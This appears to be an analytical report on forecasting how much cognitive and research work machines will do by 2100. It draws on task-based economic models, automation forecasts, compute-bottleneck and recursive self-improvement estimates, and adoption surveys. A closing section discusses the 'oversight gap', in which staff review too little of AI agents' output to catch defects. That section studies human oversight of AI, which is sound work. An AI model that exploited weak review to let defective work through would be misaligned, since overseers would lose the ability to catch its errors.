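Economic models account for the cost of machine work and the demand for it, which trends in AI systems leave out. Most of these models treat production as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Economists use them mainly to forecast growth and incomes, but the fraction of tasks that machines do is usually an input or an intermediate result, so a forecaster can take it directly from the model.

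### Tasks, prices and substitution

In the simplest version, machines do a fraction f of the tasks. A machine-done task costs p times as much as a human-done one, so p = 0.01 means machines cost a hundredth as much. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), means that when a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the others. At σ = 0, they need all tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become.

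The amount of each machine-done task, relative to each human-done one, is p^(−σ). Spending is price times amount, so relative spending per task is p × p^(−σ) = p^(1−σ). Counting f tasks of one kind and 1 − f of the other gives:

machines' share of spending = f·p^(1−σ) / (f·p^(1−σ) + 1 − f)

The table uses f = 0.9 and p = 0.01, so machines do 90% of the tasks in every row.

| σ | Amount of each machine-done task (human-done = 1) | Machines' share of the total amount of work | Machines' share of spending |
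|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 98.9% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

If the price falls a hundredfold and σ = 0.5, buyers use 10 times as much and spend a tenth as much. If σ = 2, they use 10,000 times as much and spend 100 times as much.

If σ is below 1, cheap machine work can shrink as a share of spending while it grows as a share of tasks. Suppose σ = 0.5 and machines do half the tasks at a quarter of the human price. Machine work then accounts for 33% of spending. If machines later do 90% of the tasks at a thousandth of the human price, that share falls to 22%. US business fits this pattern, since computers' share of income has fallen despite enormous growth in computing power.

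The spending share can also rise for a while if machines take over tasks faster than their prices fall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. If we assume a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, the agents' share of the combined cost rose from 27% to 38% in one month.

Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. The evidence for this range is indirect because it comes largely from how whole economies have substituted capital for labour, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks of 2100.

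### Why 99% differs so much from 100%

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI and combined it with an observation by the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer workers per product, so concerts have become expensive compared with goods. In the same way, the tasks machines can't do take up a growing share of total cost.

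This can hold the spending share steady while machines take over nearly all the tasks. In the case with σ = 0.5, f = 0.9 and p = 0.01, suppose the price of machine work halves every year and machines take over 29% of the remaining human tasks each year. After ten years, machines do 99.7% of the tasks, but their share of spending has risen only from 47% to 49%, so income statistics would show almost no change.

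The model also gives a ceiling on output. If machine work is free and unlimited, and people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, output relative to people working alone is:

maximum output = (1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

With f = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 at σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, and 100 at σ = 0.5. With f = 0.99, it is 100 at σ = 0 and 10,000 at σ = 0.5. At f = 1 there is no ceiling, which is why Aghion, Jones and Jones treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With f = 0.9, it is about 370 at σ = 0.61 and more than 700,000 at σ = 0.83, and both values of σ are within the range that one of the main forecasting models allows.

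Unlimited machine work in some tasks may raise output much less if people don't move to the remaining tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a calculation by Charles Jones in which infinite automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the US economy, raises output by only 50%. The task model gives the same figure if σ = 0.5 and the amount of all other work stays the same (1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5). So modest economic growth would be weak evidence against a high machine share of cognitive labour.

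### The task model applied to research

Aghion, Jones and Jones also applied the task model to the production of ideas, and Tadepalli adapts it to AI research. He separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work AI systems do with the available computing power.

This is one way AI's capability can exceed its use, even in a company that wants to automate everything. Suppose the AI systems a laboratory can afford to run supply as much labour as its staff. In the model, once AI can do half the tasks, learning to do more adds nothing to output because the laboratory has no more AI labour to use. Even if AI could do 90% of the tasks, it would still supply only half the labour, and researchers would continue to do some of the work it could do.

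Tadepalli also converts METR's time horizon into a share of tasks. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimates how working hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths, using 96 METR tasks that people had been timed completing. On the resulting curve, the share of work that only people can do falls in proportion to h^(−k), where h is the horizon and k is about 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

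For example, suppose AI with a 16-hour horizon can do half of a field's work. After seven doublings, when the horizon reaches about a working year, people would be essential for less than 0.1% of that work. But Tadepalli's range for k is 0.52 to 1.87, and at the low end people would be essential for 4%.

The assumption that only task length matters is doubtful. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate by type of work was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The conversion helps show how quickly a growing horizon could raise the share, but the last few per cent depend on tasks that METR's collection hardly covers.

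Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, model science in general and assume that people remain necessary. They divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them, and assume that at least some of this work requires human judgement, especially where data are scarce. Under that assumption, the machine share can't reach 100%. However, they limit the assumption to roughly the next ten years and don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgement. Their model is therefore a reason to expect people to be working in laboratories in the 2030s, but it doesn't cover 2100.

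### Restrepo's argument that wages become a negligible share

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers the case in which no essential task needs people. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and stand-up comedy is probably supplementary.

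Restrepo assumes that computing power can do all bottleneck work at some finite cost, and that computing power keeps growing. If people still did some of the bottleneck work, its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile, so machines eventually take over all of it. From then on, a worker can't earn more than the cost of having computers do the same job. Total wages therefore can't exceed the value of the computing power that could replace the whole workforce. As the economy acquires many times that much computing power, wages become a negligible share of income.

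A simplified calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose replacing all human work would take H units of computing power, the economy has Q units, and all income comes from human work or computing power. Wages are then at most H / (H + Q) of total income, which is 50% if Q equals H at the start. If computing power then tripled every year, the limit would fall to about 1% in four years. If it grew by only 4% a year, the limit would fall to about 5% after 74 years.

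The first assumption is the most important, because the result could reverse if even 1% of essential tasks permanently needed people. With f = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and machine work at a millionth of the human price, people would receive 91% of the spending. Task models can therefore lead to Restrepo's conclusion or the opposite one, depending only on whether the last tasks can be automated. Much of the uncertainty is about physical work, because a computer can't replace a water main without robots, materials and energy.

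Computing power might also stop growing. If it levelled off at nine times the amount needed to replace everyone, the limit on wages would stay at 10%. Chips need electricity, land and minerals, and the supply of these may not be able to grow forever. But the growth only has to last until computing power far exceeds human labour, which could happen well before it reaches any physical limit.

Some buyers may also insist on a human worker. If customers refuse a machine priest or nursery teacher at any price, the cost of computing power does not limit what a human in that job can earn. If households always spent a tenth of their income on such services, wages could not fall much below a tenth of total income. This objection seems stronger for personal services than for research or infrastructure, where customers mostly care about the result.

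Even if Restrepo is right and the wage share falls close to zero, people could all still have full-time jobs in supplementary work while machines produced nearly all the output. The human share would then be close to zero by income but much higher by hours on today's scale. The political effects would depend partly on who owns the machines.

### Forecasts of the automated fraction

Models that put numbers on automation disagree enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

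Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates. He multiplies the share of the economy in tasks that AI takes over by the savings on each task. About 20% of the economy consists of tasks exposed to AI, and he assumes that automating 23% of these is worthwhile, so AI takes over 4.6% of the economy. His upper limit for the resulting increase in GDP is 0.90% over ten years, as quoted by Agrawal and colleagues. Acemoglu excludes any effect of AI on science, because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". His estimate therefore can't be used to project how much research AI could do, and he did not intend it to extend to 2100.

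The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that analyses economic policy, extended this method to 2075. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both economists start from the same classification of tasks. Much of the gap arises because Arnon includes tasks that AI can do 50% to 90% of, which Acemoglu treats as not exposed.

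With the same 23%, Arnon projects that the affected share of the economy will grow from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades, while savings on labour costs rise from 25% to 40%. GDP is then 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would have been without AI, and 3.7% higher in 2075. We can roughly reproduce the 2075 figure by assuming that wages are 60% of the income from the affected tasks (0.15 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 3.6%).

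The formula limits growth even when automation is extensive. Suppose that 80% of the economy is exposed, automation is worthwhile for 80% of that, and it saves 80% of labour costs. Machines then take over 64% of the work, but GDP rises by only 31% (0.64 × 0.8 × 0.6). The formula counts savings on today's work but, as Arnon acknowledges, leaves out new products and faster innovation. A low GDP projection may therefore result from the formula as well as from the automated fraction.

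The projected fraction of tasks automated already looks low for some kinds of work. Arnon puts exposure at 63% of tasks in computing and mathematics, 31% in the life, physical and social sciences, and 13% in installation, maintenance and repair. If 23% of the exposed tasks in each group were worth automating, about 14%, 7% and 3% of all tasks would be automated. In August 2026, Claude already led 26% of Anthropic's research. One AI company isn't representative of an occupation, but its example shows how quickly a projection to 2075 can become outdated if it assumes AI's abilities will stay close to their early-2020s level.

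In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, AI's abilities instead grow with effective compute, and about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of the work and AI that can do 100%. The gap depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs and how fast companies can supply it. For example, if full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold each year, the gap lasts four years. If it takes only 100 times as much, the gap lasts two years. AI also speeds up research and attracts investment along the way, which shortens the gap.

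Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) has a similar structure but also calculates how much investors would choose to spend on computing power. More computing power automates more tasks, which increases output and pays for further investment. According to Tadepalli, GATE uses σ = 0.61, with 0.83 as the upper end of its range. Both GATE and Davidson's model assume that enough computing power will eventually automate everything. If some tasks need something else, such as data that nobody has collected or a change in the law, the automated fraction levels off earlier.

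Jones and Tonetti project from past automation and find that growth accelerates only gradually. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise the results, output is 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Tasks are complements in the model, so the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others.

| Model | What it implies about automation | Assumption that matters most |
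|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 5% of the economy within ten years | AI's abilities stay limited, and science doesn't change |
| Arnon | about 15% of the economy after two decades | Exposure grows only because some sectors grow faster |
| Jones and Tonetti | continues gradually | Slowly improving human work limits output |
| Davidson | from 20% to 100% in about three years | The second milestone needs a limited multiple of the first one's compute |
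| GATE | can reach 100% | Computing power is sufficient, and investors pay for it |

For 2100, a model in which AI's abilities keep growing seems the better starting point, because holding them nearly constant for 75 years contradicts their growth since 2022. Davidson's model and GATE are weaker on how long organisations take to change. Arnon has better evidence, since he compares AI with personal computers, the internet and other technologies. Typically, 40–50% of workers used such a technology by the end of its first decade, and adoption slowed sharply after that. A forecaster could take the growth in capability from Davidson's model or GATE and the delay in adoption from Arnon.

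If neither seems reliable, the simplest projection is that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Starting from half of a fixed list of tasks in 2026, they would do 76% of the list by 2100 at a rate of 1% a year and 95% at 3%.

### Does computing power limit automated research?

The fast forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical of this in their 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that research depends on experiments and equipment as well as thinking. A company with a million artificial researchers but no additional chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

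The reply is that researchers with more time can save computing power by designing experiments more carefully, or by learning from small models what they would otherwise have tested on large ones. Whether this is enough depends on another elasticity of substitution, between researchers' labour and computing power. Labour can make up for a shortage of computing power if this elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops the acceleration.

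Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated how much more computing power the companies used per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means that computing power and employees are good substitutes.

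They then tried a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments at nearly the scale of the largest models. Because those models keep growing, each experiment becomes more expensive even as chips get cheaper. The elasticity was now −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make computing power an absolute limit. The same companies' records support both sides of the dispute, depending on what counts as an experiment.

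The data are too weak to settle it. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which makes the number of large experiments constant. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. In their own theory, an elasticity just below 1 has the opposite implication from one above 1.

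OpenAI has asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. They would typically give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The answers suggest that AI labour is currently worth giving up a lot of computing power for. They don't show whether that would still be true with a hundred times as many agents, which is what the elasticity describes.

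METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, as Infobae reports, saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even if the conclusion is correct, computing power could limit progress later, since a company can cover a shortage temporarily by moving chips from other uses.

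### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Feedback from AI to AI research can speed up progress without being strong enough to keep accelerating it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. It requires that:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better methods on AI > 1

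For the first factor they use 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

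To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start, and used a fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think the effect is growing.

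The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One study cited in the paper puts the annual improvement in efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research resources are growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. In a July note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

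In an October paper, Tadepalli also finds the outcome close to the threshold. He estimates that each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, and the acceleration continues only if that figure is at least 2. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The outcome depended mainly on how fast efficiency improves. The acceleration was self-sustaining in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest improvement and in none of the fifth with the slowest. He leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so his result doesn't answer Erdil and Barnett.

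METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November, after both papers. Its finding that progress had roughly doubled in pace can be consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, because feedback below the critical strength could have the same effect. Suppose each gain in AI leads to a further gain x times as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to 1 + x + x² + …, or 1/(1 − x) if x is below 1. At 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, x is 0.6 and the total is 2.5. Feedback at 60% of the critical strength could therefore eventually more than double the pace, and progress would slow again if companies stopped adding chips and staff.

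The productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff doesn't clearly pass the threshold either. Their self-reported productivity multiplier doubled, from about 6 to 12, in the few months between Claude Mythos 5 and the model they were using in October. If that took four months, and Anthropic's version of the index rose at its recent rate of 29 points a year, productivity grew by about 7% per index point. These self-reports are weak evidence, and the two versions of the index may not be exactly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the feedback had become self-sustaining by October.

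Self-sustaining feedback in AI research might also do little for other fields at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI's own methods, from broad ones that the rest of the economy can use. AI might become extremely good at work that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at work that needs physical trials or field data. The machine share of AI research could then approach 100% decades before the share in biology or water supply does, so a forecaster would need a separate projection for each field.

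## Combining the methods into a range for 2100

No single method gives the machine share in 2100, but a forecaster can combine surveys, trends in AI systems and economic models in five steps:

1. Fix the unit and the list of tasks.
2. Estimate when machines will be able to do those tasks.
3. Add the delay before organisations use the machines.
4. Subtract the work that people reserve for themselves.
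5. State the result as a distribution.

In their RAND review of methods for forecasting AGI, Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is used in ordinary products and workflows, and both from when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The review isn't systematic, and language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, so it is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as evidence for any particular date.

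### The task list and the date of capability

A forecaster could project the machine share of today's cognitive tasks in the United States, weighted by the hours people now need for them. But a list of today's tasks will become outdated. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 60% of current US employment is in job specialties that appeared after 1940. If work changes as much again by 2100, the list will omit most of the work done then, so the projection also needs a second figure for that work.

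A single year is a poor summary of when machines will be capable. Sarma and colleagues give specific AGI dates a low rating for robustness and the general shift towards earlier dates a high one. They use "robustness" to mean that a signal is consistent and independent, not that it is accurate. For cognitive work, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a usable range of dates, from a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 to an 80% chance by 2100. The panel's definition allows AI to cost five times as much as human labour, but if its price halved every two years, it would match human wages in less than five years.

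### The delay before adoption

Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. AT&T retired its last manual exchange 59 years after introducing its first dial telephones. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also help organisations adopt it, for instance by redesigning their workflows. But people can start using a chatbot without changing anything else about their work, whereas handing a whole job to AI raises questions of liability, regulation and staffing.

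The forecaster can combine the delay with the panel's dates by asking how early AGI would have to arrive for adoption to be complete by 2100.

| Delay | AGI must arrive by | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 80% |
| 35 years | 2065 | 60% |
| 50 years | 2050 | 40% |
| 61 years | 2039 | 20% |

The delay matters a great deal on these dates, but much less on the AI Futures group's dates, because even a 61-year delay from 2027 would end in 2088, before 2100. The table also treats adoption as all or nothing. Many organisations would have switched well before the end of the delay, so the expected machine share would fall less sharply than the chance of complete adoption.

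#### What firms are doing now

Many firms use AI, but few have handed much work over to it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* cites the same survey's July figure of 21.7%. Over the winter and spring, 20% to 23% of firms had expected to use AI within six months, so their short-term expectations were about right.

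A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), finds that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds of users rely on AI only to augment tasks, and only 2% of firms report that AI has reduced employment.

Agents are closer to automation, because they can carry out several steps of a job on their own. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at various levels in their organisations. The share of organisations scaling up agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Of all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT but only 3% in manufacturing. Their organisations are unlikely to be typical of US firms, because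 nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly.

Cost is already one cause of delay. About a fifth of the respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Another cause may be that the benefits are hard to see in the accounts. The share attributing any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. People can misjudge their own productivity, however. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

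Many more workers in small businesses use AI than automate work with it. According to MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, half of the workers surveyed used AI, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all the workers, automated workflows with minimal human involvement. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All of those firms were alumni of a Goldman Sachs business programme, so the 86% is probably too high for small firms in general.

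None of these surveys measures the delay, because they don't record when AI first became able to do each task. To measure it, researchers would have to record the year AI first passed a blind test on a task and the year half of the relevant organisations had handed that task over to AI. Until someone has done this for a range of tasks, it seems reasonable to try delays from about 10 to 60 years and report how much the result changes.

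### Work that people keep for themselves

People may keep doing some work even when machines are better at it. The law can require a person, as it does for grid operators, and customers may insist on one, as with priests or nursery teachers. An organisation may also require a person to answer for certain decisions, such as dismissing an employee or ending a patient's treatment.

There is little direct evidence of customers' preferences. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. The survey doesn't show how much those customers spent, or whether they valued human work for its own sake or wanted a person because AI still makes mistakes. Better machines would weaken the second motive. In the same survey, 14% of businesses were being paid to fix AI's output,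 work that would also shrink as AI improved.

The forecaster should subtract only the reserved work that machines would otherwise do. Suppose that organisations have adopted machines able to do 90% of the hours on the list, and that people reserve 15% of all hours. If a third of the reserved hours are in tasks that machines can't do anyway, the machine share falls from 90% to 80%. Subtracting the full 15 points would count that third twice.

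#### Choosing research goals

People still direct research strategy at the leading AI companies, according to Sarma and colleagues. That could be because machines aren't yet good enough at it or because people want to keep doing it, and only the second reason would still apply once machines improved.

Choosing goals involves at least two kinds of decision. Picking a promising question within a field depends partly on prediction, and machines could become better at it than people. A laboratory that insisted on human choices would then get fewer results for its money, so this work seems unlikely to stay human everywhere. Deciding what research is for, such as whether to spend more on malaria or on ageing, depends on what people value. AI could predict the results of each choice, but it could not show that one was better without a standard for comparing them. People have a stronger reason to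 keep this decision, though a funding agency could still start routinely approving whatever an AI system recommends.

If people kept these decisions, the machine share of tasks would hardly change. For example, 10 research programmes, each with 1,000 projects of 100 tasks, would have a million tasks altogether. If people choose the question for every project and machines do everything else, people do 10,000 tasks, or 1%. If people set only the goals of the 10 programmes, they do about 0.001%. The machine share could therefore be 99% or more whether people choose all the goals or none of them.

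### Three outcomes and two sets of weights

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They reduce the possible results for cognitive work in 2100 to three outcomes and compare the weights two forecasters might give them.

| Outcome | Machine share | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations adopt capable machines for nearly everything | 95% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Slow adoption or reserved work leaves much of it to people | 60% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
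| AI stops improving, or society restricts its use | 30% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Weighted mean** | | **about 72%** | **55%** |

A's mean is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 71.5%, and B's is 0.2 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 55%. Neither mean matches any of the three outcomes. A government that planned for 71.5% would have too many trained people if the share turned out to be 95%, and far too few if it turned out to be 30%.

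Most of the uncertainty lies in the weights. If the machine share in every outcome were five points higher, each mean would rise by only five points. Replacing A's weights with B's lowers the mean by more than 16 points, although the two forecasters agree on which outcomes are possible. Publishing the whole distribution is more informative. A and B both consider anything from 30% to 95% possible, but A gives the highest outcome a 50% chance and B gives it 20%.

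The earlier steps help explain such a disagreement. A might assume a 35-year delay, which gives a 60% chance of complete adoption by 2100, and a five-in-six chance that people reserve little of the work (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). B might assume a 50-year delay, which gives a 40% chance of complete adoption, and an even chance that people reserve little of the work (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). They can then argue about the delay and the reserved work separately, and look for evidence on each.

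### Common errors

A projection that changes units partway can show growth that never happened. According to the think tank EIG, the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services had reached 10% by September 2025. In November, the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure was 17.3%. Most of that jump must come from the new wording. Changing how firms are weighted can have a similar effect. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the employees, so if only they used AI, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% weighted by employees. A sudden jump where one data source replaces another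 is a sign of this error.

Forecasters can also mistake capability for adoption. In 2017, Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation each a probability of at least 97%. The National Academies point out that employment in those four fields grew by 19% over the next seven years. As with radiologists, machines may still have taken over many of the tasks, but it was wrong to read the 97% as a forecast that the jobs would vanish. The error is easy to spot when a text moves from what machines "can" do to what they "will" do without mentioning a delay.

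Some forecasts hold only if nobody slows AI development, and people who quote them often leave out this condition. The AI Futures group's dates depend on it, and Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue. Suppose a forecast gives a milestone an 80% chance if nobody intervenes. If a long slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would lower the milestone's chance to 40%, the overall chance is 68% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4). A reader should be suspicious of a forecast that gives no probability for a slowdown, a war or a collapse in investment.

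Treating related forecasts as independent makes a range too narrow. If each of ten forecasts has a typical error of 20 years and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 6 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 18 years, hardly better than for a single forecast:

typical error of the average = 20 × √(1/10 + 9/10 × 0.8) ≈ 18

Sarma and colleagues advise readers to compare the assumptions behind forecasts rather than average the forecasts, and warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Yet they call surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models independent when they argue that the move towards earlier dates in all three is a strong signal. People who answer surveys and people who trade on prediction markets see much of the same news about AI, so the signal is probably weaker than they suggest. The clearest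 sign that forecasts are not independent is that they share authors, data or parameters.

Extending a short trend for 75 years can give almost any answer. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. If that fall had continued, adoption would have reached zero. Between January and July 2026, the Census figure for firms rose from 17.7% to 21.7%, and at that rate it would reach 100% in 2036. Comparing the length of the data with the length of the projection, here half a year with 74 years, can catch this error.

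### Checks in 2030 and 2040

A projection for 2100 should include forecasts for earlier dates, written so that someone else can check them. One such forecast might be, "If governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI development, there is a 40% chance that by 2040 machines will do at least half of the US cognitive tasks on the 2026 list, weighted by hours." The forecaster should publish the list and the weights, define a deliberate slowdown, and define what counts as a machine doing a task, for which AL4 or above would be a suitable standard.

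The next table lists suggested indicators to record and the thresholds at which they would change the weights. The thresholds are judgements, since nobody has enough data to derive them.

| Indicator | Latest value | Give 95% more weight if | Give 95% less weight if |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | 21.7% (July 2026) | above 60% in 2030 | below 40% in 2040 |
| AI-using firms that only augment tasks | 66% (winter 2025–26) | below 33% in 2030 | above 50% in 2040 |
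| Large organisations scaling agents | 40% (mid-2026) | above 80% in 2030 | below 60% in 2040 |
| AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic (August 2026) | above 50% at several companies in 2030 | below 50% in 2040 |
| Hours on the task list that machines do at AL4 or above | no measurement | above 30% in 2030 | below 30% in 2040 |
| Hours on the task list that law reserves for people | no measurement | below 5% in 2030 | above 20% in 2040 |

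The 50% threshold for AI research comes from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest that people should reconsider their assumptions about longer timelines if AI passes it, or if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. They are wary of thresholds that automatically trigger a policy, because AI has already passed many milestones without any dramatic change in policy. In a forecast, though, fixed thresholds prevent the forecaster from deciding afterwards what would have counted as a mistake.

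Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the weights. Suppose that machines do less than 30% of the listed hours in 2040, and that the chance of this result was 10% if the world was heading for a machine share of 95%, 40% if it was heading for 60%, and 80% if it was heading for 30%. The new weights are the old ones multiplied by the matching chances, then scaled to add up to 1.

| Outcome | A's old weight | A's new weight | B's old weight | B's new weight |
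|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| **Weighted mean** | **about 72%** | **about 51%** | **55%** | **about 42%** |

The gap between the two means shrinks by about half, but only because A and B agreed on the three chances, so they should write those chances down in advance as well.

The forecaster should also keep the old dates next to the new ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern, based on limited data, in which experts tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks them. If a forecaster writing in 2026 expects AGI in 2045, and in 2040 expects it in 2059, the distance is still 19 years, and the method has probably not accounted for what happened in between. A statistical office that rewords an indicator's survey question, as the Census Bureau did in 2025, should likewise ask some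 firms the old version and others the new one for at least a year, so that later readers can connect the two series.

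## Checking whether people can still supervise the work

When machines do a large share of the work, people remain in charge only if they can tell when the machines are wrong and do something about it. Epoch AI's AL4 and the rules for grid operators both assume that someone can, but the machine share doesn't show whether they can. AI could lead 90% of the work both at a laboratory where staff check it carefully and at one where they approve it without checking.

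### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI's output for errors. By this definition, a manager who approves an experiment without understanding it provides no oversight. There is an oversight gap when the work gets less oversight than it needs.

How much checking the work gets depends partly on capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available for it. But a company can have plenty of capacity and still check too little, because checking costs money and delays releases. In that case, hiring more reviewers would achieve little.

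Suppose AI writes 1,000 pieces of code a month and 40 of them contain a serious defect. Staff have time to review 500 pieces, chosen at random, and catch three quarters of the defects in those. They find 15 defects, and 25 get through. If AI's output doubles and everything else stays the same, staff still find 15, but 65 get through. For only 25 to get through again, the share of pieces with a serious defect would have to fall from 4% to about 1.5%.

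Automation can change every number in this example. The table sorts the main effects that Chan and colleagues list.

| | Narrows the gap | Widens the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | AI makes fewer errors than people | AI makes more errors, produces more to review, or raises the stakes of each decision |
| Capacity | Researchers have more time to check, with better tools and fuller records | Fewer researchers remain, they know the systems less well, or they can't follow the results |
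| Oversight achieved | Software watches agents continuously, which people would not accept for themselves | People give agents instructions and stop watching, or decide in a hurry |

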